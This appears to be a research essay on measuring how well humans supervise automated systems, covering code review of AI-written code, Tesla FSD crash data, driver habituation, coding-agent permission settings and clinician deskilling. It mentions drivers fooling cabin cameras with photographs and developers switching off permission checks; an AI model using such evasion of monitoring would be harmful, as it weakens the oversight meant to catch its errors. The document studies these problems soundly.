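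If human review had been catching many serious errors, we might expect more problems as it declined. He and colleagues found no such increase. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. This is some evidence that human review deserves little credit. But automated review grew from 19% to 84% of pull requests over the same period and may have caught errors that people no longer caught. Counting reversals also misses many defects, particularly those that take more than a few months to cause harm.

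Open-source projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts human review comments per thousand lines in AI research and development projects. By June 2026, the rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was 36% of its early-2024 level. The rate for other pull requests had also fallen, to 46%, so people taking AI-written code less seriously can't be the only reason. Reviewers may have too little time for any of the code, or some of the other code may be AI-written too.

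*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. In the part about review problems, 35% said that at least half the time they didn't review as thoroughly as they wanted. While 47% said this had become more common since AI-assisted coding began, 19% said it had become rarer. One developer said of colleagues who submit code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

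In Newman and colleagues' survey, most respondents who used AI for reviewing thought it made their reviews better and faster, but they reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't use it. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to use AI, so this result doesn't show that AI fails to help. Labeling AI-written code won't help reviewers much, because about 90% of pull requests carried a label by the end of He and colleagues' study, and reviewers can't give extra time to that many.

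### Planting errors at a realistic rate

None of these studies measures how many errors people catch in their own work when errors are as rare as they are in practice. Errors are far too common in the laboratory experiments, and the company records don't show what reviewers missed.

Researchers can plant errors in live work, as Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) did in a university programming course with 917 students (*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*). When the AI wrote a correct solution, a second step usually replaced it with one that ran but contained a small bug. The students knew to expect mistakes and saw the failed tests, so the study measured how they repaired errors rather than whether they noticed them. A study of noticing would have to hide the failed tests and make the bugs rare.

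For permission prompts, Anthropic's method would work almost unchanged on volunteers' own projects, since it alters only the text of the prompt. Suppose the researchers plant one dangerous command in every 1,000 prompts, and each developer sees 100 prompts a day. Each developer would then see one planted command every two weeks. Estimating a catch rate near 14% to within three percentage points takes about 500 planted commands, which 100 developers would see in 50 working days. The study would need somewhat more people than that, because the five or so results from each developer are likely to be similar.

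A second group should get the same commands at a rate of one in 50. If this group catches a far larger share, rarity is the problem, and an employer can improve supervision by permanently planting extra errors, as airports do. If both groups catch about 14%, rarity isn't the cause, and the prompts or the habit of clicking through them would need to change. Both groups' commands should include some that the automatic check allows.

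Such a study has to last for months, and the overseers may well find the work dull. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months with eight tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students as part of their ordinary jobs. The tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections had any effect. A better interface made the work more interesting, but the uncertainty remained. If researchers planted errors, they could tell overseers whether they had caught them, but the study would then not be entirely realistic, because real overseers often never learn what they missed. Researchers could withhold the results from some participants until the end to see how much the catch rate depends on feedback.

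## What crash and fleet data on Level 2 driving can show

Judging a system by its average requires a reliable way to measure the average. Driving is the best place to look for one because people drive billions of miles a year with Level 2 systems, and police, insurers and the cars themselves record the crashes. IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compare cars that have such a system, whether or not the driver had turned it on, with similar cars that don't have one, so their method can easily miss a real effect. Tesla compares miles driven with its system on to miles driven by hand, a method that can easily show an effect that isn't there.

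### The Nissan and BMW studies

In 2021, HLDI studied insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and for BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. Some of the cars had automatic emergency braking. Others also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and some had a Level 2 system, which adds steering to keep the car in its lane. According to IIHS (2024), claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for Rogues with automatic braking, 13% lower for BMWs with it, and 25% lower for BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control. Adding the Level 2 system brought no further significant reduction for either make.

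Even the 25% may have little to do with the cruise control. Cicchino (2024) points out in *Convenience or safety system?* that BMWs with cruise control also had better automatic braking. It combined a camera with radar, and on some models it worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph.

Insurance claims include many parking-lot scrapes, which a Level 2 system can't prevent. Cicchino, of IIHS, therefore used police reports from 17 US states and counted only rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender. The table compares Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, to Rogues with only the matching emergency feature.

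| Type of crash | Motorway-type roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, compared with automatic braking alone | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure, compared with lane-departure prevention alone | 25% lower | 31% lower |

The motorway column on its own looks like a success for ProPILOT. But drivers seldom use it on slow roads, where the gap was at least as large. A system that is switched off prevents nothing, so something else about these cars or their owners probably made the difference. Headlights are one candidate, since Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good ones, and the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark. If the unknown advantage is equally strong on motorways, ProPILOT's own effect on rear-end crashes there is

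0.74 / 0.57 = 1.30

or a 30% increase. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range from a 17% decrease to a doubling. For BMWs, Cicchino could compare only lane departures, because of the difference in automatic braking. The rate was 11% lower with the Level 2 system, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 17% higher.

A null result like this is weak evidence about what happens while a system is on, because drivers use it for only part of their driving. If the system is on for a share u of the relevant miles and multiplies the crash rate by r while on, the comparison between cars shows a ratio of

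1 − u(1 − r)

Cicchino cites a trial in which Volvo drivers used their system for between 8% and 20% of motorway miles on average, depending on the version. If BMW drivers used theirs for 20%, a system that prevented half of all lane-departure crashes while on would lower the overall rate of these crashes by 10%, and one that prevented all of them would lower it by 20%. The confidence interval for the BMWs includes both reductions, but it is also consistent with the system increasing these crashes by 85% while on.

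The studies show more clearly what buyers gained overall, which was little. They also avoid a problem with Tesla's figures, because a driver who turns the system off in heavy rain still counts as having it. Cicchino mentions a 2022 study that compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise in a similar way and found no meaningful difference in crash risk. But these are all early systems, and drivers have since used newer ones for far more of their driving.

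### Tesla's collision rates by road type

Tesla owners in North America drove 1.9 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) between January and October 2025. In its safety case for European approval, Tesla compares these miles with miles driven manually in Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic braking. It defines a major collision as one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys.

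| Road type | Major collisions with FSD | Per million miles with FSD | Per million miles by hand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

These differences aren't due to chance. Breaking the data down by road type removes a large distortion, because highways have the fewest collisions per mile and made up 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles. With all roads pooled, the collision rate is 61% lower with FSD than with manual driving. If the FSD miles had the same mix of roads as the manual miles, it would be 48% lower.

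Differences in weather, traffic and other conditions remain within each type of road, because Tesla didn't control for them. Suppose that on highways, 30% of manual miles are in conditions where crashes are five times as frequent, but only 5% of FSD miles are. If the system made no difference at all, its crash rate relative to manual driving would still be

(0.95 + 0.05 × 5) / (0.70 + 0.30 × 5) = 1.20 / 2.20 = 0.55

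which is the 45% reduction in the table. The figure for arterial roads is harder to explain away. Under the same assumptions, drivers who never used FSD in dangerous conditions would bring the ratio down only to 0.45, whereas Tesla measured 0.31. Either drivers are even more selective on those roads or FSD, with a driver watching, prevents some crashes there.

Tesla's own figures for Europe show that crash rates can differ widely even when nobody is using FSD. On highways, Europeans driving Teslas by hand have 0.117 major collisions per million miles, 45% fewer than North Americans driving by hand. Tesla reports the same highway reduction for FSD, so FSD in North America did no better on highways than Europeans driving by hand. On local roads the difference was only 4%, which could easily be chance, but on arterial roads FSD's rate was 43% lower than even the European rate.

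### Criticisms of Tesla's public claims

Tesla has made much bolder claims in public. In July 2025 its finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer, and its website later said seven times safer than the average US driver. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method behind these claims, and ten called the result misleading marketing. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026), Tesla sent Swedish officials the sevenfold figure in April 2026 and had earlier sent another regulator, RDW, a link to its safety report. RDW told Reuters that it doesn't rely on "marketing claims or external statistics".

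Tesla didn't answer Reuters' questions, but in its published method it calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct and statistically valid one. Several of the criticisms don't apply to that comparison.

Tesla counted crashes in which airbags deployed for its own cars, but for the US average it counted crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, many of them too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both, the tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. Tesla answers that the towing data match its own definition more closely than the other federal sources do, because one of those consists mostly of minor crashes and another only of fatal ones. But the towing data also record whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have compared airbag crashes with airbag crashes. This error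 doesn't affect the table above, because Tesla applies one definition to all its cars.

Relying on airbags and speed changes to detect crashes may also leave many that kill or injure pedestrians out of both columns of the table. If a two-tonne car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by less than 2 km/h. Tesla records even a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or a restraint deploys. A regulator who wants to know whether FSD is safe for people outside the car would also need police or hospital records.

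Comparisons between Teslas and the average US vehicle are affected by the age of the cars. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, according to figures cited by Reuters, and newer cars of every make have more safety equipment. Tesla's data give an idea of the effect. When people drive by hand, its early cars without active safety features have two to three times as many major collisions per mile as its later ones. Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. For its study of lane changes, Tesla limited the manual group to cars with the same hardware whose owners had opted in to FSD. It describes no such limit for the collision rates, so the manual group there may include older cars and different kinds of owners.

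**Crashes just after the system turns off.** Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash, which it says allows for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take over. US rules require manufacturers to report crashes up to 30 seconds after a system turns off. The longer period will include some crashes that have nothing to do with the system, but the shorter one can leave out a crash in which FSD put the car in a bad position and the driver spent more than five seconds trying to recover.

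In a comparison within Tesla's fleet, any crash left out of the FSD total presumably counts as manual. Leaving crashes out affects the FSD rate much more than the manual rate, because FSD had 382 major collisions and manual driving had 12,668. If another 100 crashes happened between five and 30 seconds after FSD went off, counting them under FSD would raise its rate by 26% and lower the manual rate by less than 1%. Tesla could show how much the cutoff matters by publishing the totals at both five and 30 seconds.

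In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object that Tesla's crash counts depend on cars transmitting their own data (Senator Markey's office, 2026). A crash that destroys the car's communications may never be counted, and the letter cites reports that this has happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla acknowledges that its method has limitations, including unreported incidents, but considers the benefit of FSD too large for them to matter.

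If manual crashes go missing from the data as often as crashes with FSD on, the ratio between the two crash rates stays the same. But a driver who isn't watching may not brake, so crashes with FSD on could be more violent and more likely to cut off the data. NHTSA found a related problem while investigating crashes in glare, fog and dust. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the agency from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with the system engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it examined.

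For the European safety case, Tesla and RDW spent several months auditing the collision data, including whether each crash was correctly classed as FSD or manual. Such an audit is a good way to catch mislabelled crashes, but it can't find a crash that the car never transmitted unless the auditors also compare Tesla's records with police or insurance records.

The most serious objection to the comparison within Tesla's fleet is that drivers choose when to use the system. Reuters cites research showing that drivers often avoid assistance systems in complicated traffic. They can also take over just before a difficult junction, so that the junction counts as manual driving. Tesla partly answers this objection with tests on fixed routes in six European cities. It ran more than 230,000 tests on features such as roundabouts and crossings, recorded the weather and time of day, and reports no safety-critical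 events. Fixed routes stop drivers from choosing the easy roads, but Tesla supervised these tests, so they don't show how safe the car is with a customer who is tired of watching it.

Waymo can largely avoid this problem because its robotaxis have no driver to switch the system off. It compares them with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the types of road, and uses the same definition of a crash for both. A maker of a Level 2 system could get closer to this by random assignment. Tesla, for example, could offer owners a free month of FSD and choose each owner's month at random. Comparing the crash rate over all miles driven in the free months with the rate in the other months, whether or not the system was on, would remove the effect of drivers' choices. Major collisions are rare, so the trial would need many cars, but Tesla has more than three million in the United States.

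### Evidence from European roads

Before the Dutch approval, Tesla had little driving in Europe from which to calculate a crash rate. In October, Claims Journal published a Reuters investigation, *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), in which seven traffic-safety researchers examined the European studies. All seven said that Tesla had far too few miles with FSD to compare with the hundreds of millions its customers drive by hand, and that the studies gave no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

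Tesla's safety case for FSD in Europe covers too little driving to show whether the system has fewer major collisions than people driving by hand. Its engineering drivers covered about 756,000 miles with FSD there in 2025, and Tesla reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". European owners driving by hand on the same mix of roads would be expected to have only 0.18 major collisions over that distance. Even a system with five times their collision rate would have a 40% chance of having no major collisions.

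Tesla therefore relied on other signs of danger, such as hard braking, sharp cornering, and use of the horn and turn signals. The researchers considered hard braking a better sign than horn or turn signal use, though nobody has firmly established how any of these relates to crashes. The horn is an especially odd choice for a supervised system because FSD doesn't sound it. The driver has to notice a problem and react, so less honking could mean fewer conflicts or less attentive drivers.

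Tesla's engineers are also trained to use the system with as little input as possible. Tesla considers this an advantage because their results reflect the software's own behaviour. But their results, like their habit of checking mirrors before lane changes, may not apply to ordinary owners. Even with these engineers, automatic emergency braking came on slightly more often per mile on local roads than when ordinary owners drove by hand, though this is based on only 37 events.

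Matta's *150 vs. 1* reports customer data from Belgium for mid-June to the end of August 2026. Away from motorways, Teslas had one collision in 9.5 million km with FSD and 150 in 146.9 million km of manual driving. The rate with FSD was nearly ten times lower, but a second collision would have cut the advantage to less than five times. With only one FSD collision, the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to more than 99% lower, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, drivers chose when to use the system, and most had been supervising it for less than three months. The gap was much smaller on motorways.

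Outsiders can make such calculations only when somebody publishes the figures. In August, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) reported in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that regulators were withholding the data behind the Dutch approval. Mannes later reported that Tesla had published its safety case ahead of the EU vote. This was an improvement, since the safety case gives mileage and collisions by road type and quarter. But the figures are totals, so outsiders can't sort the drivers into groups or check how Tesla classified a particular crash. A spokesman for the European Transport Safety Council suggested to Reuters that Tesla give its data to a university for independent checking, which would allow this analysis without making the raw records public.

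### What US crash reports leave out

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires US manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. They don't have to report how many cars have the system or how far people drive with it, so the reports alone can't give a crash rate. In a letter, two senators complain that NHTSA doesn't verify the safety statistics that companies publish, and that Tesla is the only manufacturer to redact crash details regularly. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, for reasons that Tesla redacted.

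NHTSA regards the reports as an early warning of defects, not as a way to compare makers. The reports have served that purpose by prompting the investigation of crashes in poor visibility. The senators want NHTSA to also collect miles driven, the number of cars, road type and operating conditions so that it can calculate crash rates.

Even complete crash reports would leave out the errors that drivers caught. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen video of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on crossings. Human supervision worked in those cases, but without a count of such cases, nobody can calculate how often drivers miss the system's errors.

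Suppose a system has one crash in five million miles. If its drivers caught four other dangerous errors over that distance, they missed 20% of the errors. If they caught 999, they missed 0.1%. The crash rate is the same in both cases, but in the first the system makes far fewer dangerous errors, and in the second it depends almost entirely on its drivers to prevent crashes. A regulator deciding how much credit to give human supervision needs to know which case applies.

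Manufacturers could use recordings of takeovers to estimate how many of the system's errors drivers catch. But drivers also take over because they are impatient or want a different route, so an analyst would have to simulate what the car would have done otherwise and count only the takeovers that prevented a crash.

### How the harm is spread across drivers

Suppose Tesla's figures were free of all these problems. The average with FSD, pooled over all roads, is 0.2 major collisions per million miles. Very different populations of drivers could produce it:

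| | All drivers alike | A tenth of the miles poorly supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per million miles, best-supervised nine tenths | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Collisions per million miles, worst-supervised tenth | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Collisions in the worst tenth, out of 382 | 38 | 210 |

Every driver in the first population is well below the manual-driving average of about 0.5. In the second, the worst-supervised tenth of the driving is more than twice as dangerous as that average and accounts for over half of the collisions. Both populations pass the average standard equally well, but the second might fail a tail standard.

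Major collisions are too rare for researchers to identify dangerous drivers from their individual crash records. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year at 1.1 major collisions per million miles would have one about every 90 years. Researchers therefore have to group drivers by something that doesn't depend on who crashed.

Warnings from the driver monitoring system are the obvious measure of attentiveness. Tesla could rank drivers by warnings per hour of FSD use over three months, divide them into ten groups with equal mileage, and count each group's collisions and miles over the next three months. Using a later period matters because a driver may get a burst of warnings on the same trip as a crash, or drive more carefully after crashing. Tesla should also report how often each group crashes when driving manually, so that a regulator can compare the group's crash rates with and without FSD.

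The 382 collisions are enough for this comparison. If warnings were unrelated to danger, the worst group would have had about 38 collisions, give or take a dozen. A group with twice the average rate would have had about 76, so even a much smaller difference than the one in the table would be easy to see.

The ranking would probably understate how much drivers differ. As the two fatal BlueCruise crashes showed, a camera can class a driver who is looking at a phone as attentive, which would put such drivers in the groups with few warnings. Also, only about 3.1 million of the 13 million lane changes that followed a warning within seven seconds came after a request to look at the road. The rest came after requests to put hands on the wheel, which may be a weaker indicator of attention.

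Tesla could start with those lane changes. In a study covering most of the same period, it recorded 42 minor collisions in 377 million lane changes with FSD, too few to compare by how attentive the driver was. But it also recorded nearly 84,000 forward-collision warnings, which the car gives when it is closing too fast on something ahead. If lane changes after a request to look at the road were no more dangerous than others, they would account for about 500 of these warnings. If they accounted for 2,000, that would be strong evidence that lane changes are more dangerous when the driver has looked away, and it would weaken Tesla's case for letting the car make them at such moments.

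## How deployment changes who supervises and how well

Suppose Tesla published its 2025 collision figures for drivers grouped by how many attention warnings they got. The figures would describe who used the system that year and how they behaved. A regulator has to make decisions about later users, who may be different people if the system is released more widely. Any estimate of how well people supervise a system comes from before its release or from an earlier period of use, so the population may have changed by the time anyone relies on the estimate.

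In the example used so far, attentive overseers miss 5% of dangerous errors, inattentive ones miss 80%, and the inattentive group supervises a tenth of the use. Suppose a new version makes half as many dangerous errors. More people want it, and it seems to need less watching, so the inattentive share of use rises to 30%. The average miss rate is then

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 80% = 27.5%

instead of 12.5%. Where the old version made 1,000 dangerous errors and overseers missed 125, the new one makes 500 and overseers miss about 138. The software is twice as good and the harm is 10% higher. If w is the inattentive share of use, the two versions do equal harm when

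½ × (0.05 + 0.75w) = 0.125, so w ≈ 0.27

Under the average standard, the 10% rise shows up only if somebody measures the miss rate again. Under the tail standard, it can go unnoticed even then, because the worst tenth of overseers still miss 80% of errors but now face half as many, so the harm under them has halved. If a maker claims no credit for supervision, worse supervision doesn't weaken its safety claim, although new users may use the system where it makes more errors. Conditions on overseers can prevent the shift, but only if the maker keeps enforcing them as sales grow.

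The average can reach 27.5% by at least three routes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Route | A change that gives an average of 27.5% | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different people join | Use doubles, and half of the new use is inattentive | Control who gets access |
| The same people relax | Attentive overseers stop paying attention for two ninths of their use | Better alerts, feedback |
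| Skills fade or never form | Attentive overseers miss 22% of errors instead of 5% | Training, practice without the AI |

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A model is performative if using it changes the data that people then judge it on. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts credit risk. Its customers change their finances to get a better score, and the predictions stop working.

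Let θ be a model, D(θ) the data that arise once people use it, and ℓ the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on one piece of data z. The theory distinguishes two kinds of good model:

- A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss when each candidate θ faces its own data, D(θ).
- A performatively stable model θ* has the lowest average loss when every candidate faces the same data, D(θ*).

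The example shows how the two can differ. The table gives the number of missed errors, over the same amount of use, for each combination of software and overseers.

| | Overseers as they were with the old version | Overseers as they became with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 125 | 275 |
| New version | 62 | 138 |

The new version is better in both columns, so it is the stable choice. But the combinations that last are 125 for the old version and 138 for the new one, so the old version is optimal. A trial before release would measure the 62, and the new version would appear to halve the harm. If the maker discovered the problem and went back to the old version overnight, people used to the new one would miss 275 errors until they became careful again.

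If the maker can keep the inattentive share below 27%, the new version does less harm than the old, so this isn't an argument for selling worse software. The theory is also simplified, because D(θ) depends only on the current model, while an overseer's habits depend on months of experience with earlier ones.

### Who joins after the first release

Tesla's early access programme shows how far the first users can differ from later ones. The beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) went at first to a few hundred employees and even fewer customers. Tesla later chose customers by a safety score based on factors such as hard braking, following distance and how often Autopilot had shut off because the driver ignored its warnings. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla FSD Beta now available to anyone in North America*, the first wave needed a score as high as 100, and Tesla gradually lowered the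 requirement to 80. MobileSyrup reported that more than 160,000 owners had the software by mid-September 2022. That November, Tesla dropped the requirement and opened the system to every owner in North America who had bought it, at a price that had reached $15,000 (Hope, 2022, *Tesla’s Full Self Driving Software Now Open to All*).

A collision rate for the first drivers to get Tesla's software would have come from people picked for careful driving. They also had a reason to drive carefully while Tesla was scoring them, and that reason ended when they got the software. The score mostly measured how people drove by hand, so it may have been a poor guide to how they would supervise the software. Still, radiologists who read scans well without AI usually read them well with it, and the same may be true of drivers. To find out whether later drivers supervised worse, Tesla would have to compare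 them with the first group over the same months, because the software was changing too.

Coding agents are also reaching new kinds of user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to infer users' occupations, where possible, and rate their apparent expertise at the task in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups were managers, salespeople and lawyers.

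Success varied more with knowledge of the task than with occupation. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a verified success, such as passing tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for others.

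But these success figures don't measure safety. A salesperson's script that passes its tests would count as a success even if it exposed the customer list. The study also found that sessions spent deploying, configuring and running software grew from 14% to 21% of the total. A mistake in this work can affect a live system, so the damage from each missed error may be growing even if the miss rate stays the same.

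### What a month of use does to drivers

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) reports a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab in which ten people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are corrected figures. The first version gave smaller ones, but the researchers found errors and recoded all the Volvo video.

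A second study followed 29 Volvo drivers for four weeks each. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes three groups, which drove the car before or after two software updates. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third, which had updated attention reminders, did not become more distracted, but from the start its drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers couldn't say whether the updates made the difference, partly because they had also started recruiting people who drove more on highways. The third group's steady level of distraction is not reassuring, because it was already high at the start.

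In the third study, 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention only through force on the steering wheel. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Roughly half came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Only 72 warnings went beyond the first reminder, because drivers usually responded within about three seconds.

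From the first week to the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% and escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could wait, but a regulator looking only at escalated warnings would think supervision had improved by nearly two thirds. From ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, drivers looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. As the month went on, they also took their hands off again sooner after the warning stopped.

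Warnings and suspensions may not reliably show whether supervision is getting worse, because a fall in suspensions can mean either that drivers are paying attention or that they've learned the timing of the warnings. First reminders were a better indicator in this study, but drivers may learn different tricks with a camera-based system.

Sixteen of the escalations ended with Autopilot locking the driver out for the rest of the trip, and one driver caused 12 of those lockouts. That would be very unlikely if every driver were equally likely to be locked out. This is some evidence for a small group of persistently poor overseers, though one driver among 14 is too few to estimate the group's size. Taking Autopilot away from that driver would have prevented three quarters of the lockouts, but the other drivers would still have grown more distracted around reminders.

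### Sleeping drivers

NBC News found 43 public videos that seem to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026 (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, adds that California police had issued 13 citations, and that owners fool the cabin camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps with FSD on told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away".

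That is one person's description of how the calculation works, but the videos don't show how common it is. Tesla owners drive billions of miles a year with the system, and people film and post what is striking. There could also be more videos in 2026 because more cars have FSD. A driver who props a photograph in front of the lens is deliberately evading the monitoring rather than drifting into inattention, and better alerts won't change that person's behaviour. The videos do show that some determined users can get around the safeguards, which is enough for a maker to foresee the misuse.

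A maker can also change when people use the system. In September 2025, MobileSyrup (2025) described new messages in Tesla's cars that suggested FSD to drivers who were drifting out of their lane or seemed sleepy. One read "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". In a letter to the US transportation secretary, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi distinguished suggesting the system to an alert driver after a momentary drift from suggesting it to a driver whom the car has just found to be drowsy, and objected to the second (Raja Krishnamoorthi's office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026)).

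The objection is strong but incomplete, because drowsy people are also dangerous when they drive by hand. Suppose they cause 40 injuries per million hours driving by hand and 30 when supervising the system. If the message persuades them to turn the system on, its injury rate rises because more of its supervisors are drowsy, but fewer people get hurt overall. The best message would persuade them to stop driving. The *Driver Drowsiness Warning* page of Tesla's owner's manual describes an alert of this kind, which tells the driver to take a break.

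### Developers who stop giving permission one command at a time

Developers can avoid permission prompts with rules that approve commands in advance. According to Anthropic, in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written such a rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

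These figures combine new users with existing users who changed their settings. An earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, compared people by experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Selection may explain some of that gap, since people who dislike working with an agent probably stop long before their 750th session.

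Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may be sensible for work that takes an hour to go wrong, but it can't prevent a deletion that finishes in a second. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, not to stop something dangerous.

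People who give blanket permission miss every dangerous command it covers, but the extra harm depends on how many they would otherwise have caught. If people catch 14% of dangerous commands when prompted, as Anthropic's testers did, and a quarter of the commands run without a prompt, they catch about 10% overall, and the number of missed commands rises by only 4%. In the 5%/80% population, by contrast, the average miss rate could rise eightfold. A change in the population of overseers can therefore do the most harm where supervision was good, so a maker who relies on excellent overseers has the greatest need to keep measuring them.

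### Doctors' skills after using AI

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task after relying on automation for it. It makes supervision worse because when the AI overlooks something, the overseer has to find it unaided.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres, which in late 2021 began using AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

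When doctors' detection rate falls by a fifth, their miss rate can rise by a much larger proportion. If 40% of patients in both periods had an adenoma, doctors missed 29% of those patients before and 44% after, an increase of about half.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it is unclear how patients were selected and that there are no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while taking the instrument out. If the centres were busier in the second period, doctors might have spent less time looking. The share of women also dropped, from 62% of the first group to 55% of the second, but this can't explain the fall in detection because men are more likely to have adenomas. After adjustment for patients' age and sex,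 the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period, although detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and found no lasting loss of skill (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

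| | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the AI was statistically significant. After its removal, six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than at the start, five more often, and two about as often. No single doctor's change was clearly larger than chance could produce. The inexperienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some deskilling.

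The Polish study measured doctors who worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian study measured doctors after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the AI. That would do little for patients, since a hospital that buys the AI will normally keep using it. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a modest loss among experienced doctors, whose odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed could plausibly have been up to 24% lower than before.

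Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years of using it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. But as Pedersen and colleagues note, the doctors who already found the most adenomas learned faster, while those who found the fewest showed no significant change. If that holds elsewhere, average performance could improve while the weakest overseers stay where they were. Judging overseers by a tail standard rather than an average would reveal this.

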